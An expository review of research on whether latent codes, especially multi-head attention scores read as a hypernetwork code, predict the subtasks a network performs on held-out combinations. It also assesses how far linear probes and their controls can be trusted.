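# Do latent codes inside a neural network predict the subtasks it performs on unseen combinations?

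## What the question is and what would count as an answer

Compositional generalisation is the ability to carry out new combinations of familiar operations. For example, a person who can sort a list and reverse a list can usually sort one and then reverse it at the first attempt. Some neural networks can do something similar. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are tuned by training on examples. Nobody writes the operations in by hand, so it is not obvious how a trained network handles a new combination.

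One hypothesis is that the network's internal activity contains a vector (a list of numbers) whose value specifies which operation to carry out, and that the network reuses these vectors in new combinations. Researchers call such a vector a latent code. They have found good candidates in several kinds of network. It is harder to establish whether these candidates explain how networks generalise to new combinations, and the answer depends heavily on what one accepts as evidence.

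### A small grid

In *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?*, Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues (2024) made six subtasks, labelled A to F below, and built every task from two of them. That gives 15 pairs. They trained on 12 and held out three.

| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | train | train | **held out** | train | train |
| **B** | | train | train | **held out** | train |
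| **C** | | | train | train | **held out** |
| **D** | | | | train | train |
| **E** | | | | | train |

Each subtask appears in four training pairs, so the network gets plenty of practice with A and with D, but never with the two together. A network that had only memorised the 12 training pairs would have no entry for AD. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the point with invented verbs. A learner that stores "dax", "flug" and "flug twice" in a lookup table has no basis for responding to "dax twice" unless it has also extracted the meaning of "twice". The number of sets to memorise also grows quickly, from 15 for six subtasks taken two at a time to 906,192 for 32 subtasks taken six at a time.

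Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* that the argument has a loophole, because two different sequences of operations can compute the same function. For example, if a string's most frequent letter is a vowel, extracting the vowels and then finding the most frequent letter gives the same answer as doing these steps in the reverse order. If one sequence is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the test requires no new function. Pruthi and colleagues trained small networks on the final outputs of such string operations and controlled how many test sequences had an equivalent in training. Accuracy was 70% when all of them did and 4% when none did. When the operations were instead random one-to-one letter substitutions, where no two sequences are equivalent, accuracy was zero on unseen sequences of the same length.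 Networks that also trained on the intermediate results stayed near perfect on these substitutions, so the failure is not general. But a held-out cell only counts as a test if it requires a function that no training cell computes. Kobayashi and colleagues took some care over this in the grid above, sampling their tasks so that no task could belong to two cells.

The choice of training combinations also matters. If A never appeared in training, we could learn nothing about composition from failure on AD. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, add that the subtasks must not split into groups that are never combined with each other. If A, B and C appeared only with one another, and D, E and F did the same, the training data would not determine how to combine a subtask from one group with a subtask from the other. In their experiments, a few over-represented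 subtasks did no harm, but a few rare ones noticeably lowered performance on held-out combinations.

Passing a properly designed test doesn't show what method a network used. Russin and colleagues retell an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who imagined a toy language of ten names and ten predicates. A speaker might understand its 100 sentences through 20 word meanings and a rule for joining them, or through 100 separate meanings, one per sentence. The two speakers would behave identically across those sentences. Evans proposed telling them apart by introducing a new word and seeing whether understanding spreads to its other combinations, or by examining the speaker's internal states. Testing on held-out cells is a version of the new-word test. Success rules out a network that only memorized a separate meaning for each sentence, but doesn't show what the network does instead.

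Failure is also ambiguous, because a system can give wrong answers even when its internal representations are compositional. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) describes a system that is designed to represent shape and colour separately but still labels a blue circle red because it has a strong prior toward red.

### The older dispute

The debate about what is inside neural networks goes back to 1988, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued against them as models of the mind. They observed that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". Symbolic systems easily account for this because both sentences have the same parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks have no such parts, so the two abilities would be independent in a network. They also argued that a network could have both abilities reliably only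 by implementing a symbolic system. Russin and colleagues treat these arguments as two separate challenges, and think evidence about internal structure bears mainly on the second. For a long time, the behaviour of networks seemed to support Fodor and Pylyshyn. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to turn commands such as "walk left" into actions. The networks were nearly perfect when commands were divided randomly between training and test, but scored about 1.2% when "jump" appeared only on its own in training and in longer commands in the test.

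The most constructive reply was that vectors can have parts after all. Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, gives one vector $f$ to each filler (John, Mary) and one vector $r$ to each role (lover, loved). Multiplying a filler by its role gives a grid of numbers, and adding the grids gives the whole sentence:

$$S = f_{\text{John}}\, r_{\text{lover}}^{\top} + f_{\text{Mary}}\, r_{\text{loved}}^{\top}$$

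Every number in $S$ mixes information about both people, so no single unit stands for John. But if the role vectors are at right angles and have length one, multiplying $S$ by the lover role recovers the filler exactly, $S\,r_{\text{lover}} = f_{\text{John}}$. "Mary loves John" uses the same four vectors, paired the other way. Smolensky showed that recovery needs only linearly independent roles, although the calculation is then slightly longer. A network *could* therefore represent structure in distributed activity, but this doesn't show whether training on examples ever produces such a representation. Latent codes are relevant to that second question.

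### Where a code might be

Most of the evidence concerns transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, typically words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each one. Every layer computes something and adds it to that vector:

$$E \leftarrow E + \text{attention}(E), \qquad E \leftarrow E + \text{feedforward}(E)$$

The running vector is called the residual stream. Because layers add to it, whatever an early layer writes can remain available further on.

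Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. At every position, a head computes a query (roughly, what information would be useful here), a key (what information this position has) and a value (the content to pass on). It compares each query with all the keys, turns the matches into weights, and uses those weights to sum the values. The feedforward part then processes each position separately.

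A hypernetwork is a different arrangement, in which one network takes a short code as input and outputs the weights of a second network, which then processes the data. Kobayashi and colleagues used one to generate their grid. Each subtask $m$ is a complete set of weights $\theta_m$, and a code $z$ says how much of each to mix in:

$$W(z) = \sum_{m=1}^{6} z_m \theta_m$$

For a task in cell AD, only $z_A$ and $z_D$ are nonzero. The latent code $z$ is built into this design, and changing it changes what the second network computes. Nobody builds such a code into an ordinary transformer, so researchers have to look for one, though Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Attention as a Hypernetwork* that attention heads already amount to a hypernetwork.

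The grid experiment also separates task inference from task execution. The transformer receives a series of example inputs with their outputs, then a new input whose output it must predict. It isn't given $z$, so it must work out from the examples which subtasks are involved (inference) and then apply them to the new input (execution). A network could do either one well and the other badly. When the prompt names the operations, inference is nearly trivial and most of the difficulty is in execution. For that easier kind of problem, *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) reports signs that attention selects the token that names the function and the feedforward layers compute the function.

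### Probes and their scores

Researchers usually look for latent codes with a probe, a small model that predicts a label, such as the current subtask, from the network's internal activity while the network's weights stay fixed. Most probes in this literature are linear: they only take weighted sums of the activity, which a classifier then turns into a choice of label. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful one might compute the label itself instead of reading it from the activity. Even simple probes have weaknesses that need controls.

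Kobayashi and colleagues used the now-standard procedure. They ran 16,000 sequences from the training cells through the network, recorded the residual stream, and fitted a linear regression to predict the true code $z$ from that activity. Then they froze the regression and scored it on 16,000 sequences from the held-out cells.

Scoring on held-out pairs guards against memorisation by the probe, just as it does for the network. Even if the network's activity on AB bore no relation to its activity on AC, a probe could learn to recognise each of the 12 training pairs and attach the right labels to it. This would not work on a held-out pair such as AD. A high score there means that the activity accompanying A has something in common across old and new pairs, which is far more informative than a high score on the training pairs.

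Three scores recur. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right, and it works well when the labels are about equally common. When a label is rare it flatters. Schug and colleagues, for example, built logical functions by choosing a few terms from a fixed stock. If each function uses two terms out of 16, a probe that always answers "absent" for a given term is right 87.5% of the time and has detected nothing. F1 corrects for this. It combines precision (how many of the probe's detections are real) with recall (how many of the real cases it detects):

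$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The probe that always answers "absent" gets an F1 of zero.

For labels that are quantities, such as the mixing amounts in $z$, the score is R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (\text{true} - \text{predicted})^2}{\sum (\text{true} - \text{mean})^2}$$

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, one that always guesses the average has an R² of 0, and one that does worse than that has a negative R². Several of the papers also use R² for the network's own outputs. This task R² measures how well the network does the task, and it can differ a great deal from the decoding R², which measures how easily a probe can read the subtask.

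### Readable, used, responsible

Suppose a probe identifies A and D correctly on the held-out pair. This shows that the subtasks can be read from the network. To conclude that the network has learned the structure of its tasks, we would also need to show that it uses what the probe reads and that this use is why it generalises.

Testing for readability requires only the procedure above and a sensible baseline. Readability is a claim about what information is present and in what form, so the probe's success is direct evidence for it.

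A probe can't show whether the network uses the information it decodes, because the probe is not part of the network. The residual stream can contain information that no later layer acts on. Kobayashi and colleagues could read $z$ from a standard transformer on held-out pairs even though it got those pairs wrong. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in networks modified to extract the task variables explicitly. The networks extracted the variables successfully, but their later stages used them poorly.

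An intervention would show whether the network uses the code. If it does, then overwriting the activity that the probe reads as D with the activity it reads as E, and leaving everything else alone, should make the network perform AE on the same input. Another option is to remove parts of the network. Lepori and colleagues trained networks to pick the odd one out of four images, where the rule was that one shape must be both inside another and touching it. They then searched for a subset of the weights that computes "inside" and ignores "touching", and deleted it. If the network composes its answer from two subroutines, the deletion should damage judgements that depend on "inside" and largely spare those that depend on "touching". If it has stored a single template for the combination, both should suffer about equally.

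It is harder still to show that a code is responsible for generalisation. A network might use the code on every training pair but succeed on new pairs for another reason, perhaps an equivalence of the sort Pruthi and colleagues found. The most convincing evidence would come from changing how strongly the network uses the code. Weakening that use should hurt performance on held-out pairs more than on training pairs, and strengthening it should improve performance on held-out pairs. Comparisons across many networks help, but they can't settle the question alone, because something like more training data could raise both the probe's score and the held-out performance without either causing the other.

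### Operations and features of the input

Some codes describe the input, such as a code for "blue", and others specify what to do with it, such as a code for "count the circles". Both kinds can be compositional, and a probe can find both, but only the second kind counts as a latent code in this report.

A code for an operation is easy to confuse with a code for its inputs and outputs, because the two are often correlated. A rule that returns the larger of two numbers tends to produce large numbers, so a probe for the rule might be detecting their size. Schug and colleagues checked for this in a puzzle where hidden rules generate rows of integers. They plotted the candidate codes as points and coloured them once by rule and once by the size of the numbers. The clusters matched size better than rule in early layers, but closely matched the rules in the final layer.

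When the prompt names the operation, a probe may also be doing little more than recovering that name from the input. Redhardt and colleagues measured this by fitting probes to the input as well as to the hidden activity. When a written instruction named the subtasks, a linear probe scored an R² of 1.00 on the input alone, so the 0.99 it reached on the network's third layer is unimpressive. When the network had only worked examples, the probe scored −0.23 on the input and 0.90 on the third layer, which shows that the network had done some inference and put the result in a form that a linear probe could read.

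The same researchers also probed image generators given prompts such as a panda with melons for eyes in a Hawaiian shirt. They define a task broadly enough to count the panda, the melons and the shirt as its components. But these are contents of a picture, so reading them from the generator is evidence about how it represents a scene, and only indirect evidence about how any network selects an operation.

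## Attention scores as a code for operations

Most researchers look for latent codes in the residual stream, which is large and carries everything that one layer passes to the next. In *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, Schug and colleagues propose a much smaller candidate, the attention scores for a pair of tokens. Each head computes one score per pair, so a layer with eight heads produces eight. They show that these scores determine which operation the layer applies to the pair, and test whether they also predict the subtask.

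### Reordering the sums

Consider one position $q$ that is collecting information from positions $k$, and write $x_k$ for the vector at position $k$. Head $h$ gives each $k$ a score $a_{h,q,k}$, multiplies each $x_k$ by its value matrix $V_h$, and adds up the results, weighted by the scores. The layer then places the outputs of all $H$ heads end to end in one long vector and multiplies that vector by an output matrix $O$:

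$$y_q = O \begin{bmatrix} \sum_k a_{1,q,k}\, V_1 x_k \\ \vdots \\ \sum_k a_{H,q,k}\, V_H x_k \end{bmatrix}$$

Now cut $O$ into blocks of columns, $O_1$ to $O_H$, one for each head. Multiplying the long vector by $O$ gives the same result as multiplying each head's part by its own block and adding:

$$y_q = \sum_{h} O_h \sum_k a_{h,q,k}\, V_h x_k$$

The scores are single numbers, so they can move past the matrices, and the two sums can swap places:

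$$y_q = \sum_k \Big( \sum_{h} a_{h,q,k}\; O_h V_h \Big)\, x_k$$

The bracket is a single matrix, which the layer applies to $x_k$. It has the same form as the hypernetwork behind Kobayashi and colleagues' grid, $W(z) = \sum_m z_m \theta_m$. The products $O_h V_h$ play the part of the fixed matrices $\theta_m$, and the latent code is the list of scores that the heads give to this pair of tokens:

$$z_{q,k} = (a_{1,q,k},\; a_{2,q,k},\; \ldots,\; a_{H,q,k})$$

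For a small example, take a layer with two heads and vectors of two numbers. The product $O_1V_1$ copies a vector, and $O_2V_2$ swaps its two entries:

$$O_1V_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad O_2V_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

With the input $(3, 1)$, three different codes give three different results.

| Code | Operation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | copy | (3, 1) |
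| (0, 1) | swap | (1, 3) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | replace both entries with their average | (2, 2) |

Neither head computes an average. The layer performs this third operation only by mixing the two heads, which is how a layer with a few heads can apply many different operations.

People usually describe attention by saying where each head looks. The latent code uses the same scores but groups them differently. Suppose the two heads above spread their attention over three tokens like this:

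| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Head 1 (copy)** | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Head 2 (swap)** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The rows show that head 1 attends mostly to token 1 and head 2 mostly to token 3, which is the usual way to describe attention. A token's code is its column of scores. Token 1 has the code (0.7, 0.1), so the layer mostly copies it, while token 3 has the code (0.1, 0.8), so the layer mostly swaps it. The layer then adds up the three results.

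Each row in this table sums to one because standard transformers apply softmax, a function that makes a head's scores positive and makes them sum to one across the tokens. The columns need not sum to one. Schug and colleagues also studied linear attention, a simpler variant without softmax, where scores can be negative. This allows the code (1, −1), which would turn (3, 1) into (2, −2) by subtracting the swapped vector from the original.

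The reordered equation also divides the layer's work in a way that resembles the division between task inference and task execution. The query and key weights produce the code, and the value and output weights supply the operations that the code mixes. Every pair of tokens in the sequence uses the same $H$ matrices, so the layer has to handle a new combination of subtasks by mixing the matrices it already has. Schug and colleagues argue that this sharing encourages the network to reuse operations. They cite their earlier work on explicit hypernetworks, *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023), as theoretical and experimental support for the idea that hypernetworks can generalise to new combinations.

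### What the algebra leaves open

The derivation uses only the rules for adding and multiplying matrices, so it holds for any multi-head attention layer, including an untrained one with random weights. The latent codes in such a layer also specify which matrix it applies to each token, but there is no reason to expect the same code to recur whenever the same subtask does. Only experiments can show whether this happens in trained networks.

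Even in a trained network, the distance between two codes may not match how much their operations differ, because the operations also depend on the heads' matrices. If both heads in the example copied their input, the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) would be as different as two codes can be but specify the same operation. If one head's matrix had much larger entries than the others, a small change in that head's score could change the operation more than a large change in another head's score.

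A transformer layer also has a feedforward part, which the code does not describe. For a fixed code, the attention operation is linear, so it can rescale, mix and subtract entries but can't return the smaller of two numbers. To do that, a network must either vary the code with the input or do some of the computation in the feedforward part. A subtask in the everyday sense, such as "take the minimum", may therefore correspond to a code plus whatever the feedforward part does with the result.

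There are other ways to divide up the equation. An older reading of linear attention also treats it as a network that generates weights, but sums over tokens instead of heads. *In-Context Compositional Learning via Sparse Coding Transformer* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) treats the scores as coefficients for combining a learned dictionary of vectors, and looks for a task's rule in the pattern of scores across tokens (the rows of the table above).

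The choice matters because a network can carry a rule in its attention scores without carrying it in the code across heads, as an experiment by Chen and colleagues shows. They trained a one-layer network with a single head to complete a 3×3 grid of small pictures. The shapes in each picture always sat at the top left and bottom right in training, and at the top right and bottom left in the test. Standard attention produced a blur. The network drew the missing picture correctly when they modified the layer to set small scores to zero and to carry over a learned mixture of the scores from the two complete rows to the incomplete one. With one head, the code that Schug and colleagues define is a single number, which can only make a fixed matrix stronger or weaker, so the arrangement of the shapes must have been in the pattern across tokens. Chen and colleagues built the transfer step in by hand,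 so the experiment is poor evidence about what ordinary training produces.

### Logic with numbers between 0 and 1

The first test that Schug and colleagues ran uses fuzzy logic, which extends "and", "or" and "not" from true and false to any value between 0 and 1. "And" returns the smaller value, "or" returns the larger, and "not" subtracts from one:

$$x \wedge y = \min(x, y), \qquad x \vee y = \max(x, y), \qquad \bar{x} = 1 - x$$

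If the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, these give the same answers as ordinary logic.

A term joins all the inputs with "and", after negating some of them. With four inputs, each either plain or negated, there are $2^4 = 16$ possible terms. A task joins several terms with "or". Here is one with two terms:

$$f(x) = (x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge x_3 \wedge x_4) \vee (x_1 \wedge \bar{x}_2 \wedge x_3 \wedge \bar{x}_4)$$

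For the input (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.6), the first term is the smallest of the four numbers, 0.2. The second is the smallest of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, which is 0.4. The function returns the larger of the two terms, 0.4.

The terms are the subtasks in this experiment. Schug and colleagues held out 30%, 50% or 70% of the combinations of terms and made sure that every term in a held-out combination also appeared in training. The 70% split is demanding because it leaves 36 of the 120 possible pairs of sixteen terms for training, so a typical term appears with only four or five partners.

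The network is a transformer with two layers and eight heads. As in the grid experiment, the prompt contains worked examples followed by a final token with inputs but no value, and it does not name the terms.

On held-out combinations, performance improved with more examples in the prompt and worsened as the researchers held out more combinations. In the hardest split, with sequences of 32 tokens, the task R² was 0.63 for softmax attention and 0.60 for linear attention. These networks clearly learned something that carries over to new pairs, though they were some way from solving the task. (HYLA, a modified attention layer that the researchers designed to strengthen the hypernetwork mechanism, did better. Its results belong with the other interventions.)

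In a further test, every model failed on functions containing terms that never appeared in training, as the researchers expected. Someone who understood "and", "or" and "not" would have no special difficulty with a new term, because it only rearranges the same three operators. The networks instead seem to have learned whole terms. They could combine two familiar terms in a new way, but couldn't build an unfamiliar term from familiar operators. Whether they generalise compositionally therefore depends on whether one counts terms or operators as the constituents.

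For the decoding experiment, Schug and colleagues used the final token's attention scores to itself, which are eight numbers per layer. For each layer and each term, they fitted a logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs a probability) to predict whether the term was part of the function. When tested on functions from held-out combinations, the classifiers could identify the terms. The researchers plotted the F1 scores by layer but gave no numbers in the text, so fine comparisons with other studies are hard. When a function contains two of 16 terms, a classifier that always answers "present" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.125, which gives a baseline F1 of 0.22.

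This result is more impressive than a typical probe of the residual stream for two reasons. The classifier has only eight weights and a constant for each term. The network also needs both terms to produce a single output, so if the code specifies the function, it must encode both at once.

The same researchers also plotted the codes with t-SNE, a method that reduces lists of numbers to two dimensions and is designed to keep close neighbours together. The points clustered more by term than by the value of the function. These plots are useful for spotting patterns, but the classifiers provide better evidence because t-SNE distorts distances between clusters and can make groups look more separate than they are.

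### Symbolic Raven's matrices

The second task is based on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from the 1930s. Each problem shows a 3×3 grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the test-taker completes the grid by working out the rules that govern the rows. Schug and colleagues replaced the pictures with numbers so that a network would not also have to learn to process images. In their version, SRAVEN, each panel is a list of four integers, called features, each with one of eight values. Within a row, each feature follows one of eight rules.

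| Rule | A row that follows it |
|---|---|
| Constant | 5, 5, 5 |
| Add 1 each time | 2, 3, 4 |
| Add 2 each time | 1, 3, 5 |
| Subtract 1 each time | 6, 5, 4 |
| Subtract 2 each time | 7, 5, 3 |
| Third is the sum of the first two | 2, 3, 5 |
| Third is the first minus the second | 6, 2, 4 |
| Every row has the same three numbers, reordered | 1, 4, 6 (then 6, 1, 4) |

The arithmetic wraps around after eight values, as hours do on a clock.

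A combination consists of four rules, one per feature, and the same rule may appear more than once. If the order doesn't matter, there are

$$\binom{8 + 4 - 1}{4} = \binom{11}{4} = 330$$

combinations. The researchers held out a quarter of them.

The task so far would be fairly easy, because a solver could handle each feature separately. SRAVEN therefore also shuffles the features, in a different way for each column. In a simplified problem with two features, where the first goes up by 1 and the second stays constant, one row would be (2, 5), (3, 5), (4, 5). If the shuffle swaps the two numbers in the middle column, the row becomes (2, 5), (5, 3), (4, 5), and the first position now reads 2, 5, 4, which follows no rule. The swap is the same in every row, so a solver can discover it by comparing rows, but must work out which numbers belong together while also finding the rules. Schug and colleagues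 included this step because a 1990 analysis of the original test, by psychologist Patricia Carpenter and colleagues, identified it as a major source of difficulty.

With four features, the paper's formula gives 572 distinct shuffles, which multiply the number of tasks to about 189,000. Each task can generate many problems with different starting numbers. The possible problems outnumber those in training by orders of magnitude, so a network could not get far by memorising problems, even on familiar combinations.

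Occasionally, more than one set of rules fits the visible panels and they lead to different answers. This happened in about 0.3% of a sample of 4,096 problems. With four possible values per feature instead of eight, the figure was 6.4%. The 0.3% were left in because so few ambiguous problems can't have much effect on the scores.

#### Performance on held-out combinations

Scale greatly improved accuracy on held-out combinations. A four-layer transformer trained on 20 million problems solved 56.6% of the problems from these combinations with softmax attention and 56.3% with linear attention. Chen and colleagues also held out a quarter of the combinations and obtained a similar 58.1% in their own runs of a standard transformer. Schug and colleagues then increased the amount of data and the width and depth of the networks, up to 16 layers. At large enough scale, every type of attention they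 tried reached about 80%.

This is good evidence of generalisation to new combinations, but the split is easier than it may sound. For each held-out set of four different rules, 28 other sets differ by only one rule, and on average about 21 of those are in the training data, so the network has usually seen any three of the four rules together. In the previous section's grid of pairs, by contrast, the closest training pairs to AD share only one subtask with it.

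The rules also don't interact. Each number in the missing panel depends on one rule, so once the network has worked out the shuffle, it can treat the panel as four separate problems. Fuzzy logic is harder in this respect because two terms determine a single output. SRAVEN mostly tests whether the network can find and apply a rule regardless of which other rules are present, and the shuffling makes that considerably harder.

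#### Reading the rule from the code

The network predicts the missing panel one number at a time. Schug and colleagues took the attention scores that the final token gives to itself when the network predicts the last number. Each layer has 16 heads, so its code has 16 values. They fitted a logistic regression on training combinations to predict from the code which of the eight rules applied to that number, then tested it on held-out combinations, where guessing would be right about one time in eight. They report that the code strongly predicts the rule, especially in later layers. As with fuzzy logic, they show the classifier's score for each layer only in a plot.

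Each output depends on one rule, so success here supports a narrower conclusion than in the fuzzy-logic experiment. The code for "add 1" only needs to look much the same whichever three rules govern the other features, without representing the combination of all four. This is a form of reuse, and one would hope to find it if the network had learned "add 1" as a separate operation. But it provides little information about how a code might represent several operations at once.

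In early layers, the codes track the size of the numbers more closely than the rule, as the previous section described. This pattern appeared in four-layer networks and in a 16-layer softmax transformer. One natural interpretation is that the early layers gather the relevant numbers and the later ones apply the rule to them, which would also explain why decoding improves with depth. This pattern means that attention scores form a code for operations in only some layers at best, and one has to find out which.

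The rule is unlikely to show up in the later codes merely because they, too, track size. Starting numbers are random and the arithmetic wraps around, so every rule produces each of the eight values about equally often. Knowing that the answer is 7 gives no hint about whether the rule was addition or "subtract 2", so a classifier that could detect only the size of the answer would do no better than chance.

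#### Addition and subtraction

Schug and colleagues next averaged the codes for each rule and compared the averages by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. This comparison uses the codes directly, so it avoids the distortions of t-SNE. In the network with HYLA layers, addition and subtraction had nearly the same code. The researchers suggest that the network may use one operation for both and flip the sign of one of the numbers.

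This idea is appealing, and the arithmetic allows it, because if the third number is the first minus the second, then the first is the sum of the other two. It also complicates the claim that the code specifies the operation. If two rules have almost the same code but require different answers, something else must account for most of the difference, unless the matrices are large enough for the small difference between the codes to matter a lot. The sign flip could happen in an earlier layer or in the feedforward part afterwards. Testing these explanations would require examining the operations as well as the codes, for instance by applying the two mixed matrices to the same input and comparing the results.

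### How much the classifiers can tell

In their abstract, Schug and colleagues describe the code as "predictive of the subtasks the network performs on unseen task compositions". Strictly, the classifiers predict the correct rule for the problem. When the network solves the problem, that is presumably also the rule it applied. But even the best networks failed on about a fifth of the SRAVEN problems from held-out combinations. If a network answers one of these as if the rule were "add 2" when it is "add 1", a code for the operation it performs should indicate "add 2". A code that still indicated "add 1" would point to a failure of execution instead. The researchers do not separate solved from failed problems in their decoding results, so both possibilities remain open.

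It is also unclear whether the scores reflect an operation or the retrieval of its inputs. Softmax makes each head's scores sum to one, so the score a token gives itself is whatever remains after the head has attended to other tokens. The "constant" and "add 1" rules need one earlier number from the row, addition and subtraction need two, and the reordering rule needs numbers from other rows. A classifier might be able to tell some of these rules apart merely by how much attention the heads give to other tokens.

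This can't be the whole explanation. It does not distinguish "add 1" from "add 2", which need the same information. Schug and colleagues also found clusters matching the rules in all three types of attention, including linear attention, where scores do not have to sum to one. Still, the same scores express both which tokens a head attends to and what it does, so a classifier that reads only those scores can't separate the two. The analysis also covers only a small part of the attention pattern. In a sequence of 32 tokens, the final token has 32 codes in each layer, one for every token it attends to, and the analysis used only its code for itself.

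Controls matter more here than for most probes, because the derivation guarantees that an untrained network has latent codes too. One control is to fit the same classifiers to a network with random weights. Another is to fit them to the raw input, as Redhardt and colleagues later did for a different task. Schug and colleagues report neither, nor a test with shuffled labels. Their main safeguards were the evaluation on held-out combinations and the visual comparison of rules with sizes. A linear classifier probably couldn't identify the rule from the raw input, because the prompt names no rules and SRAVEN shuffles the features, but without these controls we don't know how much of the score depends on training.

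They also went beyond decoding by changing the number of heads and the form of the attention layer to see whether generalisation changed too. Those experiments help show whether the network relies on the mechanism. There was some reason to doubt that it does, since earlier studies had removed all but one head from some layers of a trained transformer with little loss in performance.

All the networks in the decoding experiments were small. A fuzzy-logic run took two or three minutes on one graphics card, and a SRAVEN run took between 20 minutes and a little over three hours. The researchers trained each network from scratch on a single type of problem, which gave them full control over which combinations it had seen. That is almost impossible with a model trained on text from the internet. But these networks had only a handful of rules to learn, so their heads could specialize in those rules.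 A language model has to use the same heads for many more operations, and a code with one number per head might be harder to read there. Schug and colleagues did train language models with 50 million parameters, but only to compare how well different types of attention predict text. They left for future work the question of whether large pretrained models develop a similar code.

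## How far the decoding methods can be trusted

The controls missing from Schug and colleagues' decoding experiments matter because a probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the network's operations, or score badly even when a good code is present. Researchers have measured both kinds of error, often by building cases where they know the right answer in advance.

### Probes that learn the labels themselves

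A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may learn to work out the labels instead of reading them from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They studied probes that sort words into 45 parts of speech using the activity of ELMo, an early language model. Their control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always have label 17. Because the labels are random, a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

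| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real task and let the probe memorise almost everything, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Linear probes do better on this test, but they still memorise a lot, scoring 71.2% on meaningless labels. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were more accurate (97.2% against 96.6%), but probes on the second layer were more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps a probe that memorises.

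Later work found problems with the measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task always gives "love" the same label, although the word can be a noun or a verb. The best model for the control task therefore just memorises each word's label, which makes the control an odd comparison for a task that depends on context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially when the network had random weights. Low selectivity may thus reflect how clearly the network's activity identifies each word, as well as the power of the probe. Despite these criticisms, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline.

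Splitting the data by combination already guards against this kind of memorising in probes of latent codes. A control task would add little, because a probe that memorised random labels for the 12 training pairs in Kobayashi and colleagues' grid would still score at chance on the held-out pairs.

Without such a split, even a linear probe can easily memorise pairs. In 11 dimensions, a flat boundary can divide 12 points in all 4,096 possible ways, unless the points all lie in a flat space of fewer dimensions. Residual streams usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a linear probe could learn any yes-or-no label for the 12 training pairs if each pair had its own tight cluster of activity. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, cites a stronger result for random points. In high dimensions, a flat boundary can very probably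 separate any one of them from all the rest, even when the number of points grows exponentially with the dimension.

The number of held-out combinations matters too. Kobayashi and colleagues scored their probe on 16,000 sequences, but these came from only three pairs. If activity on a new pair had nothing in common with activity in training, a yes-or-no probe for subtask A would in effect make one random guess per pair. It would be right on all three pairs, and hence on all 16,000 sequences, one time in eight. Their probe predicted six quantities at once, so success by chance is less likely than one in eight, but three pairs is still a small sample. The SRAVEN split avoids this problem because it held out a quarter of 330 combinations.

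### Information that was there from the start

Testing a probe on held-out combinations does not rule out that it simply reads the subtasks from the input. If an instruction names the subtasks, it also names them for new pairs, which is why Redhardt and colleagues' probe could score perfectly using only the input.

Untrained networks pose a similar problem. Layers with random weights scramble the input but destroy only some of the information in it, and a probe can often undo enough of the scrambling to find a label. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several studies in which probes decoded significant information from random features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found regions predictive of social emotions in a dead fish. In the paper's small example of the same mistake, a simple probe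 on BERT, a language model, could tell positive from negative film reviews at better than chance, even though the network's weights were random.

The remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on the same architecture with random weights and attribute only the difference in results to training. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, this test eliminates some false discoveries from probing and substantially shrinks other effects. The test on raw input is still worth running as well. A random attention layer already mixes information between tokens, so a linear probe may decode things from its output that it can't decode from the input.

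*Structured but Silent* (2026) describes a demanding version of the input test. The researchers trained probes on the language model Llama 3.1 8B to predict which capabilities a query calls for, then tested them on 220 queries with misleading wording. The probes got all three aspects of the label right for 60.5% of these queries, compared with 36% to 39% for classifiers that saw only the text. Wording, at least as these classifiers represent it, could therefore explain a good part of the probes' score, but not all of it.

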